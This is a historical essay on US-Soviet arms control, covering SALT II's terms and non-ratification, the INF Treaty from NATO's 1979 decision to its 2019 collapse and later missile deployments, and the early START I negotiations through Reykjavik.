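Carter wanted lower numbers than those agreed at Vladivostok. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* quotes him as saying he was "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward". His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, gave Gromyko two proposals in Moscow on 28 March 1977. The Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, contains both texts.

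The main proposal would have cut each side to between 1,800 and 2,000 launchers and bombers and to 550 MIRVed ICBMs. It also banned new types of ICBM and allowed only six flight tests a year of existing ones. The United States already had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and would have given up the MX, a missile still in development. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about half of its 308 heavy ICBM launchers. Heavy bombers could still have carried cruise missiles with ranges up to 2,500 kilometers, which would mainly have benefited the United States. The alternative was to sign a treaty with the Vladivostok numbers and leave cruise missiles and the Backfire for later.

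Gromyko disliked both proposals. He said that leaving out cruise missiles would only move the arms race "into a new channel", and that a weapon becomes much harder to limit once a country has deployed it. He also asked whether the next American government would discard this one's agreements. According to the Office of the Historian, he told Vance in May that the Moscow proposals had been one-sided.

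The proposal's terms support Gromyko's complaint, but the Soviets also had reasons to object that went beyond the terms. The National Security Archive's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* says that the treaty was 95 percent ready when Carter took office, and that the Soviet leader's acceptance of the Vladivostok terms had hurt him politically with his own military. Carter was also criticizing Soviet treatment of dissidents at the time.

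The cuts alone would not have protected American silos. With 150 missiles carrying ten warheads each and 400 carrying six, the Soviet Union could have kept 3,900 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs, nearly four for each American silo. The limit on flight tests might have protected the silos more, because Soviet engineers needed tests to improve their missiles' accuracy.

### Ceilings within ceilings

The final treaty fell between the Vladivostok terms and Carter's proposal. The totals below are sums of the figures each government declared at the signing, as published in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

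| What counted | SALT II ceiling | Carter's 1977 proposal | US force, June 1979 | Soviet force, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ICBM and submarine launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | none | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 550 | 608 |

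The four ceilings were nested, so a MIRVed ICBM counted against all of them, while a B-52 with cruise missiles counted against only the two highest. A country with the full 1,200 MIRVed missiles could have 120 such bombers and had to give up one MIRVed missile for each additional bomber.

The Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 weapons to reach SALT II's limit of 2,250. The United States would have had to remove 33, but its total included bombers in storage. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* put the number of deployed American weapons at about 2,150, so the Pentagon could have deployed more.

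The treaty also limited each type of missile to the largest number of warheads already tested on it. The limits for Soviet ICBMs were four warheads on the SS-17, six on the SS-19 and ten on the SS-18, which was large enough to carry many more. The United States had tested seven on Minuteman III but promised to keep to three. No submarine missile could carry more than fourteen. Even with these limits, the Soviet Union could deploy 6,152 warheads within its allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs by fielding 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s.

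Each side could test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, with up to ten warheads. An ICBM counted as new if it differed from existing missiles in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. These terms were far more precise than those of the 1972 agreement. The negotiators also settled two old arguments by making the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile and by limiting any increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent.

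The two sides left the hardest questions to a protocol that would expire at the end of 1981. It banned deployment of mobile ICBMs and of long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea. The treaty did not limit the Soviet Backfire bomber, but Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not make it capable of striking the United States. He also confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year.

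### Counting MIRVs and reading telemetry

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators adopted a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs even once, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. If one launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles.

The rule put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage because it had also tested the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 with single warheads, and any it deployed with single warheads would still count as MIRVed. Gromyko first offered to accept the rule in July 1975, in return for limits on cruise missiles. That November the Soviet delegation was still rejecting the American wording, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. Gromyko told Vance in 1977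 that the decision to accept the rule had not been easy, because it treated a single MIRV test the same as a hundred, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive transcript. The final treaty even counted every silo in two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as holding MIRVs.

The treaty also barred each side from practicing with more warheads than it was allowed to deploy on a missile. During a test, a missile could not make more aiming and release maneuvers than its warhead limit, even if it released nothing.

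Checking such maneuvers required telemetry. Soviet engineers had used a complex code to hide some of this data during tests over the Pacific in July 1978. The treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. This was the first limit on encryption the Soviet Union had accepted, but the treaty did not list the data that had to stay readable. The testing country therefore decided for itself what the other side needed to know, and the two governments argued about this for years.

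The Soviet Union also supplied official figures for its own forces, which it had not done in 1972.

### Why the Senate never voted

Ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Paul Nitze, who had served on the American SALT delegation until 1974, became the treaty's most effective critic. In 1976 he had helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials and academics who believed that the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear superiority. Ronald Reagan became a member. Nitze argued that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep all 308 of its heavy missiles, allowed the United States none, and did nothing to protect Minuteman. Supporters answered that without a treaty the Soviet Union could put more warheads on the same missiles, and that the United States remained free to build the MX, new submarines and air-launched cruise missiles. The Joint Chiefs supported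 the treaty as a modest but useful step.

In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran because of the revolution there. The posts were near the Soviet border and had intercepted telemetry from the main Soviet missile test range. The new telemetry rule was less useful if American stations could not receive the signals. The administration said it could replace the lost coverage, but the loss strengthened the argument of senators who already doubted Soviet compliance.

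At the end of August, Senator Frank Church, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that intelligence agencies had found a Soviet combat brigade of two to three thousand troops in Cuba. Church supported the treaty but faced a difficult re-election, and he said the Senate would not approve it while the brigade stayed. The Soviet government answered that the unit had been there since 1962, and American officials eventually found evidence that it had indeed been there for many years. The brigade had nothing to do with strategic weapons, but the dispute delayed the treaty by several weeks.

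Church's committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six in November. In December a majority of the Armed Services Committee endorsed a report against it, and nineteen senators wrote to Carter with serious concerns. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of the month. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate. Reagan later said the treaty was by then already "clearly headed for defeat". The committee votes show that it was in trouble, but defeating it would have taken thirty-four votes, and many senators had not committed themselves.

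### Observance without ratification

Reagan called SALT II "fatally flawed" during his 1980 campaign but observed it as president (Los Angeles Times, 1986). *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer* explained the legal position to the White House in 1986. When the 1972 Interim Agreement expired in 1977, Vance and Gromyko each promised to keep observing it, deliberately using different wording so that nobody could treat the promises as a binding agreement. As a signatory of SALT II, the United States had some obligations under international law until 1981, when it told the Soviet Union that it did not intend to ratify the treaty. From 1982 the only US commitment was Reagan's public promise not to "undercut" either agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 2025 Vladimir Putin offered a similar informal arrangement for New START.

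The ceiling of 1,200 MIRVed missiles was the first to affect American forces. The United States had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and 31 Poseidon submarines with 16 launchers each, and every new Ohio-class submarine added 24 launchers. The seventh, in 1985, would have brought the total to 1,214. In a June statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), Reagan said he would dismantle a Poseidon submarine to make room, and its removal reduced the total to 1,198. The eighth Ohio-class submarine, in 1986, would have raised the total to 1,222. Reagan retired two more Poseidon submarines, leaving 1,190 MIRVed missiles. The combined ceiling of 1,320 on MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles then left room for 130 such bombers.

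The Soviet Union dismantled old SS-11 silos as it deployed new ICBMs, and removed the missile tubes from older submarines as new ones entered service. According to Reagan's statement (Reagan Library, 1986), it was within a few launchers of both the 820 and the 1,200 limits by May 1986. Its ballistic missile warheads had grown from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 since the signing, almost entirely within the rules. But it never reduced its total force to 2,250.

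American officials accused the Soviet Union of several violations. The most serious charge concerned the SS-25, a mobile ICBM with one warhead. The Soviet Union had already declared the SS-24 as the one new type of ICBM the treaty allowed it. It said the SS-25 was a modernized SS-13, and the treaty allowed modernization if the differences were no greater than five percent. The Americans calculated that the two missiles' throw-weights differed by much more. They also charged that the Soviet Union was encrypting telemetry needed for verification, and that it had more launchers and bombers than the treaty permitted. The last charge was legally weak, because the treaty required reductions only after it entered into force.

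### The 131st bomber

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. It would remain in "technical" compliance until late in the year, when the Air Force was due to finish equipping its 131st bomber with cruise missiles. In July the administration offered to discuss the decision at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, according to the *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian* (1986). The bomber was ready on 28 November, and the United States retired nothing to compensate.

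Reagan gave Soviet violations as his main reason, and repeated this in a later order, *National Security Decision Directive 260* (published by the Office of the Historian). Internal papers suggest that the prospect of scrapping usable weapons also affected the timing. In April, Gregg and Watson told Vice President George Bush in *Memorandum From the Vice President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)* that two submarines were available to scrap that spring but that nothing would be available in November. They wondered how the Joint Chiefs would react to having to "cut up perfectly good systems" for the sake of one bomber.

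The administration could still have complied with SALT II. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* reported to Reagan in November that two more Poseidon submarines, identical to those he had retired in the spring, were due for overhaul. Scrapping one would have made room for 16 more bombers. Reagan's advisers unanimously recommended overhauling both.

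### Why each side complied

Compliance required little of the United States until 1986. It never planned to have more than 550 MIRVed ICBMs, so the ceiling of 820 did not constrain it. Reagan said that the Navy had long planned to retire the two submarines he gave up that year, because their reactor fuel was running out. The one retired in 1985 is better evidence of restraint, since he presented it as a concession to give the Soviet Union more time. Compliance would soon have required larger cuts. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, which opposed unconditional observance, estimated that by 1991 the United States would have to dismantle missiles carrying at least 1,320 warheads. The Soviet Union would have to give up 558 missiles, but only 112 of them had MIRVs.

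American officials also saw some benefit in limiting Soviet forces. Linhard and Kraemer reported that the director of the arms control agency wanted to keep observing the 1972 limits even after Reagan abandoned SALT II, and that the Joint Chiefs would probably be more comfortable doing so. Allied governments also wanted Reagan to stay within the ceilings, as did many members of Congress, whose votes he needed for the MX.

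The Soviet Union's reasons are harder to establish, because historians have few records of its decisions on compliance. Its MIRVed missile force grew almost to the treaty's limits and then stopped, which suggests that the limits had some effect. But Soviet planners had known the approximate numbers since Vladivostok and may have designed their programs to fit. The Soviet Union did not make the one large reduction the treaty required, a cut of 254 weapons to reach 2,250. It was willing to stop at ceilings it had not yet reached, but not to scrap weapons for a treaty that the United States had refused to ratify. In December 1986, after the American breach, the Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

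## The INF Treaty from 1979 to 2019 and its aftermath

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. Both countries have since fielded missiles that the treaty would have prohibited.

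### The SS-20 and NATO's decision of 1979

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometers. SALT II counted only missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers as ICBMs, so it did not limit the SS-20. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that each SS-20 carried three independently targetable warheads and had an estimated accuracy of 300 meters. Older Soviet missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, had been able to hit Western Europe since around 1960, but they carried one warhead each and were less accurate.

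West European governments feared that the SS-20 would separate their defense from America's, because an American president might not risk American cities to answer an attack on Europe alone. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned in a London speech in October 1977 that SALT had made the American promise to defend Europe less credible. American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory were meant to link the two again, because a Soviet invasion might force the United States to fire them or lose them.

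On 12 December 1979, NATO announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, all with single warheads (NATO 1979). It also offered to negotiate equal limits with the Soviet Union, and the two-part plan became known as the dual-track decision. Deployment was to start by 1983, which gave the negotiators four years.

There is little evidence that Soviet leaders intended the SS-20 to divide NATO. Vitalii Kataev, the party official whose papers Podvig used, said that the defense minister and a few party secretaries approved the missile without expert advice, under pressure from designers and factories. Savranskaya and Blanton cite his account in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Historians cannot check it because the General Staff's archives remain closed.

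### The zero option and the walk in the woods

On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger had promoted this "zero option" at a meeting in October, predicting that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it and that the United States would look good either way (*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*). Dobrynin told Paul Nitze that he could not believe Reagan was serious. The Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft on each side, counting British and French weapons toward the American total, which would have left no room for new American missiles.

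Nitze, who had led the opposition to SALT II, was now the chief American negotiator. On 17 July 1982, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise outside Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The American launchers would carry only slow cruise missiles, four to a launcher, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. The Soviet Union could keep another 90 SS-20s in Asia.

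Nitze had not cleared the offer with Washington. A White House official wrote that he had "gone far beyond his instructions", and supporters of the zero option were furious. They also objected to giving up a fast ballistic missile while the Soviet Union kept its own. Moscow rejected the formula too, and Kvitsinsky delivered the refusal in Geneva in September. In March 1983 Reagan offered his own compromise, with equal numbers of warheads worldwide at some level above zero, but the Soviet government still rejected any American deployment.

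The Soviet Union had 140 SS-20s in service at the time of NATO's decision and 360 by November 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the Pershing II deployment, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II more than the cruise missiles because it left them little time to react. Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet leaders put the missile's flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO experts calculated 15 to 20. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, attribute the gap to weaker Soviet warning systems, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. American specialists also thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership, but Soviet leaders never believed this.

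### Gorbachev separates the issues

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and talks resumed that month. In January 1986 he proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, starting with intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The General Staff had drafted the plan, partly because Soviet conventional forces would have the advantage in a Europe without nuclear weapons. By the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev had stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons. But he would sign an INF agreement only as part of a package that also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program for defenses in space.

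On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the Soviet arms control package. Yakovlev's argument was mostly about American politics. Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal, in which his staff had secretly sold arms to Iran, and his term would end in two years. If Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons before then, he needed an early agreement on something easier. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing and wanted good news for the European public. At the Politburo the next day, Gromyko suggested that they "tear the SS-20s from the package", according to the record in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. By then Soviet scientists had helped persuade him that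 SDI would not work.

In April, Secretary of State George Shultz asked for limits on missiles of shorter range as well. He wanted the right to match the Soviet force, although the United States had no such missiles in service. Gorbachev offered to eliminate them all, including the new SS-23, known in Russian as the Oka. The Soviet Union had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometers, which put it outside the treaty's range limits. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, would normally have attended the meeting, but Gorbachev brought him in only after making the offer. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime." In May, a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

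An October 1987 document that Savranskaya and Blanton found in Kataev's papers weakens the officers' complaint. It gave the real range of a modified Oka as up to 600 kilometers, and its drafters advised against telling the Americans.

The remaining obstacle was West Germany's Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. The American negotiators refused to include an ally's weapons in the treaty. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter in August by promising to scrap the missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

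### Why the Soviet Union accepted zero

Supporters of NATO's deployments can point out that Gorbachev accepted almost exactly what Reagan had proposed in 1981. Without the Pershing II, the United States would have had nothing to trade that Soviet leaders wanted removed. But the Soviet Union stayed away from the talks for more than a year after the missiles arrived, and Dobrynin wrote that Reagan's belligerence had backfired. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country between Brezhnev and Gorbachev, faced the same missiles, and neither offered to accept Reagan's terms. The deployments therefore explain what the Soviet Union gained from the treaty better than they explain its timing.

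Police estimated that half a million people rallied in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and large peace movements in Western Europe opposed the new missiles. The protests did not stop the deployment, but they made a simple, generous-sounding proposal attractive to Western governments. Gorbachev later found it hard to dismiss an offer that his own government could present as disarmament. His advisers' concern about European opinion in February 1987 is the most direct evidence that public opinion mattered to Soviet leaders.

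Economic strain gave Gorbachev a general reason to end the arms race. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country had to be free of the burden of the arms race to revive. But the treaty itself could save little money, because it covered only 3 to 4 percent of existing nuclear arsenals and the Oka missile was expensive to destroy.

Gorbachev's own thinking best explains the Soviet concessions of 1987. He overrode his senior officers, accepted much larger cuts than the United States did and offered more inspection than it wanted. Soviet military planners had already concluded in the 1970s that nuclear war would make a successful advance through Europe impossible, which made the missiles easier to give up. Reagan's motives also mattered. Many of his officials had supported the zero option because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it, but Reagan wanted to abolish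 nuclear weapons and, after Iran-Contra, needed a success.

### What the treaty eliminated

The treaty prohibited possessing, producing or flight-testing the missiles it covered. It applied to missiles with conventional warheads too, because an inspector could not easily tell whether a missile carried a conventional or a nuclear one. According to the National Security Archive, Weinberger had wanted to keep some conventionally armed missiles, but Reagan overruled him. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it bound no other country's forces.

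| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 1,000–5,500 km | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 cruise missiles |
| Range of 500–1,000 km | 169 Pershing IA | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 |
| Total destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than two-thirds of the missiles eliminated under the treaty. The gap was wider in warheads, since the SS-20s alone could carry 1,962 and each American missile carried one. To keep the process balanced, the treaty required each side to cut its deployed intermediate-range missiles to a number carrying no more than 180 warheads within 29 months, and to eliminate them all within three years.

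Neither side had to destroy the warheads. Crews could remove the nuclear device and the guidance equipment before burning, crushing or blowing up a missile. Critics at the time pointed out that the nuclear devices could be reused.

### Inspectors at the factory gates

Soviet governments had refused foreign inspectors for decades. In the spring of 1987 Gorbachev offered inspection "anytime anywhere", which was more than the American government would accept on its own territory. The final treaty limited inspectors to sites each side had declared.

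The two governments first exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base covered by the treaty. The Soviet list included 133 sites in three countries, and the American one more than 30 sites in six. Each side updated its figures every six months and used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to report when it moved or destroyed missiles and launchers. Inspectors checked the lists.

| Inspection | Purpose | Period |
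|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Count the missiles and equipment at declared sites | Summer 1988 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction | 1988–1991 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had ended its banned activity | After each site closed |
| Short-notice | Look for banned missiles at current and former sites | 20 a year at first, falling to 15 and then 10 |
| Resident | Watch what left one missile plant in each country | Up to 13 years |

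For a short-notice inspection, the team named the site only after landing in the country, which left little time to hide a missile.

The resident inspectors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Ural region, and an American plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted ICBM with a similar first stage, so an SS-20 could have left the factory disguised as an SS-25. Up to 30 American inspectors there measured vehicles big enough to hold an SS-20, X-rayed missile canisters and could have a few canisters opened each year.

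Inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced. After that, each side had to rely on its national technical means.

### Why a ban is easier to check than a ceiling

Until July 1987 the negotiators were working on a version of the treaty that would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe. About a third of the Soviet missiles covered by the talks were east of the Urals, and because the SS-20 was mobile, the Soviet Union could have moved some of them west in a crisis. The missiles each side kept would also have needed factories, spare parts, trained crews and test flights, any of which could have supported a larger, secret force.

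Suppose a treaty allows 100 mobile missiles and a country keeps 150, with 15 at each of ten bases. An inspector who finds 15 missiles at one base has not found a violation. To prove one, inspectors would have to count the missiles at seven bases at the same time, because missiles could move between visits. If the treaty bans the missiles entirely, finding a single one proves a violation. A ban on flight tests also makes a hidden force less reliable over time, because its owner cannot check whether the missiles still work.

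This advantage depends on both sides agreeing that the missile is banned. A photograph shows a missile's size but not its range, and the range seen in tests can differ from the real one, as had already happened with the Oka.

### The 9M729

Russian officials began to question the treaty well before the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* reports that by March 2005 the Russian defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, had raised a possible Russian withdrawal with his American counterpart. China and several other countries near Russia were deploying missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having. In October 2007 the American and Russian governments invited all countries to adopt the ban, but none did.

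In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia had violated the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the department repeated the finding every year through 2018. The finding concerned a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia called the 9M729.

The director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained the American case in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Russia had fired the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, and then to less than 500 from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but Coats said that together they showed Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range. He added that Russia had already deployed several battalions of the missile.

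The Russian government at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington published the name, Moscow acknowledged the 9M729 but denied testing it beyond the treaty's range limit. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officials and gave its maximum range as 480 kilometers. American officials did not attend because the missile's range could not be determined by looking at a canister.

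Russia also accused the United States of violations. Its main complaint was that a missile defense base in Romania used the Mk 41, the same type of launcher from which American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The American government replied that the land version lacked the equipment to fire them. Russia could not verify this from outside, nor could the United States verify the Russian figure of 480 kilometers. Inspections might have helped with both disputes, but they had ended years before.

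President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Russian cheating or American interest

Russia probably broke the treaty, although the American government has never published the flight data behind its charge. Two administrations with very different policies toward Russia concluded that it had committed a violation, and NATO's secretary general said the allies considered this the most plausible assessment. Russia's early denials and its earlier interest in leaving the treaty also fit the charge.

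The violation alone does not explain why the United States withdrew. The Obama administration had made the same finding and stayed in, and leaving allowed Russia to deploy the missile openly. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* argues that China's position outside the treaty contributed to the treaty's end, since China had built large numbers of missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having. Admiral Harry Harris, the US commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party. Trump mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal.

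On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The test did not prove that the launchers in Romania could do the same, but it made Russia's complaint about them harder to dismiss. Russian cheating gave the United States legal and political grounds to leave the treaty, and competition with China also made the treaty seem less worth saving.

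### Deployments since 2019

After the treaty ended, President Putin said Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO governments rejected this moratorium because they believed the 9M729 was already in service, but they did not plan to repeat the deployments of 1983. *NATO members set to say they won’t deploy land-based nukes in Europe* (Gould, 2021) reported that the allies were about to rule out land-based nuclear missiles on the continent. The new American missiles carry conventional warheads.

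The first overseas deployment came in April 2024, when the US Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the northern Philippines for an exercise and left it there. In July the United States and Germany announced that similar weapons would begin rotating through Germany in 2026. Typhon also went to Japan for an exercise in September 2025.

On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called it a combat test with a non-nuclear warhead, according to *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 4 August 2025, the Russian foreign ministry declared the moratorium over, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. That December, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia had almost finished moving Oreshniks to Belarus, much closer to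 NATO's capitals. Loss and Westgaard (2026), in *The Bear With The Bomb*, write that Russia moved some nuclear warheads to Belarus in May 2026.

In September 2026 Russia protested against American missile systems in Norway. Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova saying that such steps would "nullify the prerequisites" for talks with the United States on strategic issues. European governments are also building long-range missiles, most of which are due in 2027 or later. YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in November that NATO planned to strike military bases, depots and arms factories inside Russia if Russia attacked the alliance.

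## START I and the reductions of 1991

President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, later known as START I, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It gave each side seven years to cut its strategic forces to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, though the counting rules allowed more warheads in practice. Negotiators had settled on both numbers by October 1986 but took almost five more years to finish the treaty, partly because Soviet leaders did not want to cut offensive weapons while the United States was free to build defenses.

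### From launchers to warheads

Reagan wanted to reduce the arsenals, whereas earlier talks had aimed to cap them (Roos, 2026, *How the START Treaties Aimed to Dial Down Threats of Nuclear War*). On 9 May 1982 he proposed that each side cut its ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, with at most 2,500 on ICBMs, and keep no more than 850 missiles. A second phase would set an equal limit on throw-weight, below the existing American level.

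The Soviet Union would have had to remove more than half of its ICBM warheads, while the United States could have added some. Nitze had drawn up a plan with similar aims in 1969, according to *America's Cold Warrior*.

The Soviet government proposed a ceiling of 1,800 missiles and bombers instead. It also wanted every weapon on a bomber to count the same as a missile warhead. Edward Rowny, the chief American negotiator, rejected this counting rule because bombers had to get past strong Soviet air defenses, while missiles did not. In December 1983, after American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet delegation refused to set a date for further talks.

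### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan further complicated arms control on 23 March 1983, when he called for research into defenses that could make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

Its most ambitious part was an attempt to destroy missiles in the first few minutes of flight. A missile with ten warheads is a single target until it begins to release them, so one successful shot at that stage would stop all ten. This would have reversed the advantage that MIRVs gave the attacker. But the defender would have had to fire from within view of the Soviet launch sites, which for most sites meant firing from space.

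Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first and then use a missile defense against the few Soviet missiles that survived. When talks resumed in March 1985, they refused to cut offensive weapons without limits on space weapons. In February Nitze had said publicly that a defense was worth deploying only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the weapons needed to overcome the addition. He was also willing to give up parts of SDI for a lasting treaty. *America's Cold Warrior* reports that this made Weinberger suspicious of him, and that other skeptics thought he was repeating the mistake of 1972.

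### The reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty

Article V of the ABM Treaty seemed to rule out testing the space weapons that SDI needed. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a different reading. Its lawyers argued that Article V covered only the technology of 1972, because the treaty defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On their reading, lasers and other new devices fell under the separate statement on "other physical principles", which restricted deployment but did not mention testing.

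Opponents replied that Article V banned all space-based systems, whatever their technology. They read the separate statement as addressing the one gap Article V left, which was new kinds of fixed, land-based defense. The negotiating history supports them, because the compromise Smith's delegation reached on future technology exempted only fixed, land-based systems.

According to Burr, Reagan said the narrow reading could set SDI back. But after protests from Congress and allied governments, his administration promised to keep its tests within that reading for the time being. Senator Nunn studied the ratification record in 1987 and rejected the new interpretation, and Congress then refused to pay for tests that depended on it. The Clinton administration formally restored the narrow reading in 1993.

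### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometers inside the border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, although the ABM Treaty required such a radar to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed.

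Reagan brought up the radar at Reykjavik, but the Soviet Union kept to its explanation for years. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar, and in October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it had been an open violation.

The radar was probably meant to close a gap in Soviet warning of submarine-launched missiles from the north Pacific. A legal site would have been in the far northeast, where construction was harder and more expensive. American congressmen who visited in 1987 saw an unfinished building with no protection against attack, which made it poorly suited to guiding a national missile defense. The violation was clear but had little military effect. It did more political damage because it gave American critics of arms control a proven case of Soviet cheating.

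### The night session at Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986. American officials had expected little more than preparation for a later summit. In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) found that the best outcome hoped for in a State Department briefing book was a compromise on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Gorbachev instead offered to halve all strategic weapons.

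Nitze and Marshal Akhromeyev worked on the details from eight in the evening until the next morning. *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986, Record of Conversations* (1986), the Soviet account, shows that Akhromeyev first proposed that each side halve every category of its forces. This would have left the Soviet Union with about 700 ICBMs and the United States with 510. Nitze would not accept unequal totals. After a break to consult Gorbachev, Akhromeyev agreed to equal limits, and they settled on 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads for each side.

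The Soviet Union had already proposed a limit of 6,000 "nuclear charges" a year earlier, but that total included bombs and short-range missiles on bombers, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*. Akhromeyev now suggested counting a bomber armed only with these weapons as one warhead, however many it carried. Rowny recalled discussing a similar solution with Soviet officials in September.

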